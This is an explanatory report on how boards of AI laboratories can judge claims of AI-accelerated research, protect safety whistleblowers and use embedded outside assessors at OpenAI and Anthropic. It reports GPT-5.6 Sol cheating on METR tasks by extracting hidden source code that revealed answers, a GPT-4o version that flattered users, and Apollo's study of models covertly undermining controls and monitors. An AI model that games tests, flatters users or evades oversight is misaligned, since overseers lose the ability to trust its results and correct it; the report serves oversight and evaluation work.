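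Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what an eightfold increase in code might mean for research output (Kwa 2026). Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa assumed that new code is as good and as concise as old code, and applied several standard economic models of how people divide their time. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output.

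Kwa states that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The conclusion depends most on the assumption about the code. If a model writes twice as many lines to do the same thing, eight times the code represents only four times the work. Even a correct estimate of each researcher's output would not give the company's rate of progress, because researchers share limited computing power.

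Evidence from other companies gives reason for caution about the quality of AI-assisted code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the firm Faros AI gathered from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time spent reviewing changes, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than output.

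These growth rates do not prove that AI made the teams worse off, because a large percentage rise from a very low starting point may not matter much. They do show how a manager could report a real increase in code while colleagues spend much of the time saved on checking and repairs. Some of these problems are probably less serious at an AI laboratory, where researchers throw away a lot of experimental code anyway. Others may be more serious, because an unnoticed bug in an experiment can make a useless idea look like a discovery.

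### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testing a model by itself avoids having to estimate what people would have done without it, but it also involves choices. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

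METR could count an attempt in which a model cheats as a failure, discard it, or count it as a success. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate would be 30% if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 60% if it discarded them, and 80% if it counted them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented case | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
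|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Throw it out | 3 of 5, or 60% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 8 of 10, or 80% | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The invented model falls below the 50% mark for tasks of this length under the first rule and above it under the other two. The choice of rule affected GPT-5.6 Sol's result in the same way, on a larger scale. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, so how METR counted a handful of attempts could change the estimate a lot. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

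METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a question about research because a faked result is not completed research. But if a model that cheated on a task could have solved it honestly, 11.3 hours is too low. For someone worried about hacking, the cheating is also evidence of skill.

METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but a director who saw "11.3 hours" beside it would naturally assume that it was based on that figure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research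 were becoming harder to measure.

### What a director should ask

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the subject as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Directors can ask for the information that companies don't release. At Anthropic, they could start with the full version of METR's assessment.

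If an executive tells the board that AI has made research 1.7 times as fast, a director should first ask what the baseline is. It might be the same people without AI, the company a year ago, or a forecast. The executive should also make clear whether the number refers to individual tasks, researchers, or the models the company ends up with, and whether it includes unreleased models.

Directors can next ask management how the result changes under other reasonable choices, such as using a different starting date, counting uncertain cases as failures, or having people instead of a model rate a sample of the work. If the figure stays between 1.6 and 1.8, the board can rely on it for most purposes. If it ranges from 1.3 to 2.8 and the policy's threshold is 2, the company does not know whether it has crossed the threshold, and the directors should discuss what to do.

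They should have that discussion before the next figure arrives. If managers have agreed in advance on the method, and on what they will do if the figure reaches 2, they will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result by saying that the benchmarks were too easy or the comparison period was unusual. They may still have good reasons to change the method, since these measures go out of date quickly. A director can then ask them to report results from both the old and new methods for at least one period.

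## Employees and outside assessors as independent sources for the board

Even when a director asks management to report a figure by two methods, both results come from management. To learn what management has left out or does not know, a board needs to hear from other people. Employees often see a problem first, but they depend on the company for their pay and usually for shares. Outside assessors don't work for the company, but they generally see only what it agrees to show them.

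### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement was confidential. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth.

Altman said he had not known that OpenAI could cancel earned shares in this way, and that he should have. Vox then published company documents with such terms and his signature. The signature does not prove that he knew of the terms, because chief executives can sign papers without reading them closely. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

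The terms could do harm even if OpenAI never enforced them, because departing safety researchers would have had a large financial reason to be vague if a director asked why they were leaving.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and to protect employees who went public after other routes had failed. Companies had more reason to resist the last request, because an employee who goes public decides alone which secrets are safe to reveal.

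### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The next week, the three wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, saying that the dismissals had made people at OpenAI afraid to speak. They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, keep its promise to embed outside assessors, and avoid developments that would make models' reasoning harder to monitor.

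Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, he said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told he had talked too much to outside safety groups, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

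Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about less monitorable models to The Information, a technology news site.

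OpenAI replied on 9 October. In a statement quoted by Financial Express, it said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It alleged a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and denied that it had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

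Documents could settle part of this dispute. The researchers say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face inquiry, while OpenAI says they were clear. If a written rule in force that summer forbade sharing what Korbak told METR, his good faith might be a reason for leniency, but OpenAI would have had a real reason to act. If there was no such rule, OpenAI punished him for wrongly guessing what it would allow.

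Outsiders do not have the policies or the messages, and METR declined to comment. Outsiders also cannot compare the three researchers' treatment with that of colleagues who made similar mistakes, which is often the best evidence of whether an employer's stated reason is the real one. Employers seldom publish personnel files, and OpenAI may be unable to describe the information without revealing it. But the company has alleged something worse than the letter describes without specifying it, so the researchers cannot answer the accusation.

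The SSC is in a much better position because its members could ask for the investigation file, read the policies and interview the three. Balesni says he coordinated some of his outside work with board members and senior executives, so a few directors may already know whether that part of his account is right. It is not publicly known whether the committee has looked into the case.

OpenAI's board has a practical reason to review the three researchers' dismissals itself, since the remaining researchers will decide from this case how freely they can talk to outsiders. If the three did break clear rules, that finding would be more reassuring from directors who had read the file than from the executives who dismissed them.

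### Whom California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, which sets deadlines for reporting incidents, has also protected some whistleblowers at frontier developers since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not forbid these employees from making a disclosure, or punish them for it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

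The employee can take the matter to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include METR or journalists, so Korbak's messages to METR would probably not have counted as protected disclosures, whatever they contained. He and his colleagues would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for something they had reported internally, but they have mainly described a dispute about outside contacts.

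SB 53's special protection does not cover contractors or employees in other jobs. A salesperson who learns that a safety test was faked would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports suspected violations of the law to the government or a superior. If an employee who qualifies under SB 53 shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

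Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report such concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report monthly on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person.

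The law's reporting procedure gives directors information that management might not have volunteered, but the information may come late. In the first section's hypothetical laboratory, an engineer could have followed the procedure exactly and reported the crashed tool two weeks before the launch, yet the directors might not have read the report until two months after the model went on sale. Anonymity also offers less protection in a small team. If four people knew about the crash, a manager could probably guess who wrote the report.

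At OpenAI, the duty falls on the developer, presumably OpenAI Group PBC, while the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. The two boards overlap enough that the reports should reach the committee, but sending them there directly would be simpler.

### From testing finished models to working inside the company

Outside testing predates these laws. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described such work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal pilots, and argued for formal arrangements with guaranteed access.

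METR got considerably more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies showed METR their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies approved which non-public information it could include.

The Hugging Face breach strengthened the case for going further. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version shortly before release could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on company procedures that nobody can test by sending questions to a model, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.

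On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the laboratory with nearly the same access as its staff. Altman promised the same at OpenAI, using the words "employee-like access".

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise to give the assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

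| Assessor | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
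| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | May not publish results on internal-only models |

The subjects are well chosen. Transluce is examining the kind of gap in testing that allowed the release of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether training rewards models for undermining controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

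The access is much narrower than Altman's phrase suggested. Transluce, a nonprofit, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read selected tests and many past records. It can request more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse, and it will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

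METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and wanted to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. A second METR assessment, on monitoring, still depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Her count is consistent with OpenAI's published descriptions, which mention conversations with researchers for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR.

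Assessors' lack of access to Slack matters because informal messages are where people first mention that something looks wrong. The engineer in the invented laboratory reported the crashed tool in a team chat. Without that chat, an assessor who had the test results, the model and the official documentation could have missed the error that a colleague saw in passing.

Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't tell Apollo something a manager would rather keep quiet without OpenAI learning of the contact. This comes weeks after OpenAI dismissed an employee who says he was fired for how he talked to METR. OpenAI may only want to protect its secrets, but the rule will probably deter cautious employees.

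OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It has some reason to be cautious about security. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An assessor that holds several laboratories' secrets is an attractive target, so its security has to be about as good as theirs.

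The first public complaint from an assessor came quickly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that brief report is accurate, Apollo may be unable to answer most of its four questions. But the complaint may reflect only an early disagreement about the first stage, which the two sides could still resolve.

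### Disputes, publication and money

Transluce has published the clearest procedure for disagreements. It takes them first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC, and it can also raise concerns directly with the SSC. The SSC will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

This may be the most valuable term for directors in any of the four agreements. Most of the public argument has been about what assessors may publish, but a director who has the full text can read what is redacted for outsiders. The committee will also be able to compare what management told it about the alignment tests with what Transluce found.

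The publication terms matter more to everyone else. OpenAI may ask Transluce and Apollo to remove confidential information, and both may explain how the removals affect their conclusions. Apollo's agreement does not let OpenAI demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a similar rule on access, under which OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons but not because it looks bad.

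Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. The rule is sensible, because the 2023 memo about Altman showed the risk of passing on a colleague's account without checking it. But it means that Apollo needs management's consent to publish a fact that only employees know. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers would at least learn that there was something to ask about.

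Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and office space. OpenAI also had to approve the individual staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. METR took no payment for its August inquiry at OpenAI either. It has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to turn down a bad agreement.

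Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi also thinks the pilot looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence, and its help may make the models safer. Still, it is closer to a consultant than an auditor, because OpenAI might one day want to buy it and its reports go mainly to the researchers it is working with.

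There are personal connections too. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and he now sits on the committee where METR might naturally take a dispute. The field is so small that a rule against all such ties would exclude most of the people who understand the work, but directors should know about these ties before they read a report.

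### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic was quicker and has given one assessor far more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

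Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An employee who informally mentions a doubtful result to METR is therefore doing what the company asked, while an OpenAI employee might need permission to have the same conversation with Apollo.

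METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Assessors in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Assessors in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

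Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had only recently become more open.

METR's assessment of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published three weeks later, shows how much the exact terms matter. According to METR, Anthropic redacted it extensively under a right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic had just announced a narrower right, but the work had begun in August, so the older terms may have applied. METR was free to say that Anthropic had redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

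When METR is the only assessor with wide access, nobody else can check its judgment against the same evidence, a weakness that four assessors with narrow access do not have. Anthropic's middle tier could address this problem if it brings in a second group for the most important questions.

### What the Accord and the laws require

Both companies link their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

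Anthropic describes the relevant pledge as a commitment to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could probably satisfy that with a team that works inside it for a year or a firm that reads its policies for a week. OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its four pilots but did not mention Altman's stronger promise, and thezvi took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from that promise. A company that publicly says it follows the Accord but doesn't could still face a claim like California's, that it misled the public.

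SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance and how they use outside assessors, and to follow what they publish. It does not require an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 would require outside audits for large frontier developers.

The European Union's code of practice is the most detailed on who inside a company should do what. A signatory counts as meeting its commitment on internal responsibility if it assigns four tasks:

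- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company handles severe risks.
- Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates.
- A different executive, who does not run research or products, supports and monitors them.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the whole process works.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These roles closely resemble the three lines of defence that Schuett proposed, with the board above them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee fits the oversight role well. At Meta, which did not sign the code, the same people assess and approve models, and the code would call for more separation.

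Signatories also agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply. The Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it against them since August 2026.

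### Whether an assessor chosen by management can be independent

One objection to embedded assessment is that management picks the assessor, often covers its costs and decides what it may look at. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Experts quoted by Reuters raised the question of how assessors were selected at both companies.

Payment is the easiest of an outside assessor's incentives to deal with. Some assessors already refuse it, and listed companies pay their own financial auditors. But even a research group that refuses payment needs access to the best models to do interesting work and attract staff, and only a handful of companies can provide that access.

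Accounting is a more useful comparison for how assessors are selected. Since 2002, US law has made a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The auditor may still want to please the finance director, but the finance director cannot dismiss it. Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. That comparison fits the assessors' access but not their appointment, because a bank doesn't choose its inspectors or tell them which records to examine.

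An AI laboratory could adopt the accounting arrangement without waiting for a law. At OpenAI, the SSC could choose the assessors, approve their scope and hear their complaints before the executives do. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust already approves the reviewers of Risk Reports and could do the same for embedded assessors. Directors would need technical advice to choose well, and management would still control the computers. But an assessor who found something embarrassing would know that its next contract depended on the people who most needed to hear about it.

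Scope is the hardest part of the objection to answer, because even an honest assessor can miss the problem. The August inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, for example, left out the staff's earlier warnings because its agreed questions did not cover them. Apollo and Transluce both negotiated the right to explain publicly what they could not examine, which is a partial remedy. It works if somebody reads the explanation and has the power to widen the next inquiry, and the directors are the obvious people to do that.

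Companies have reasonable grounds to limit scope, because an assessor allowed to look at everything may finish nothing in six weeks, while a narrow question can produce a firm answer. Having four credible groups inside OpenAI is also much better than having none, as thezvi acknowledges. His most serious criticism is that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That question matters to a board at least as much as whether a particular model misbehaves, because directors rely on those practices for every model.

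OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It is meant to include information on how test results influence model release decisions, which would let an outsider compare the results with what the people deciding on a release were told.
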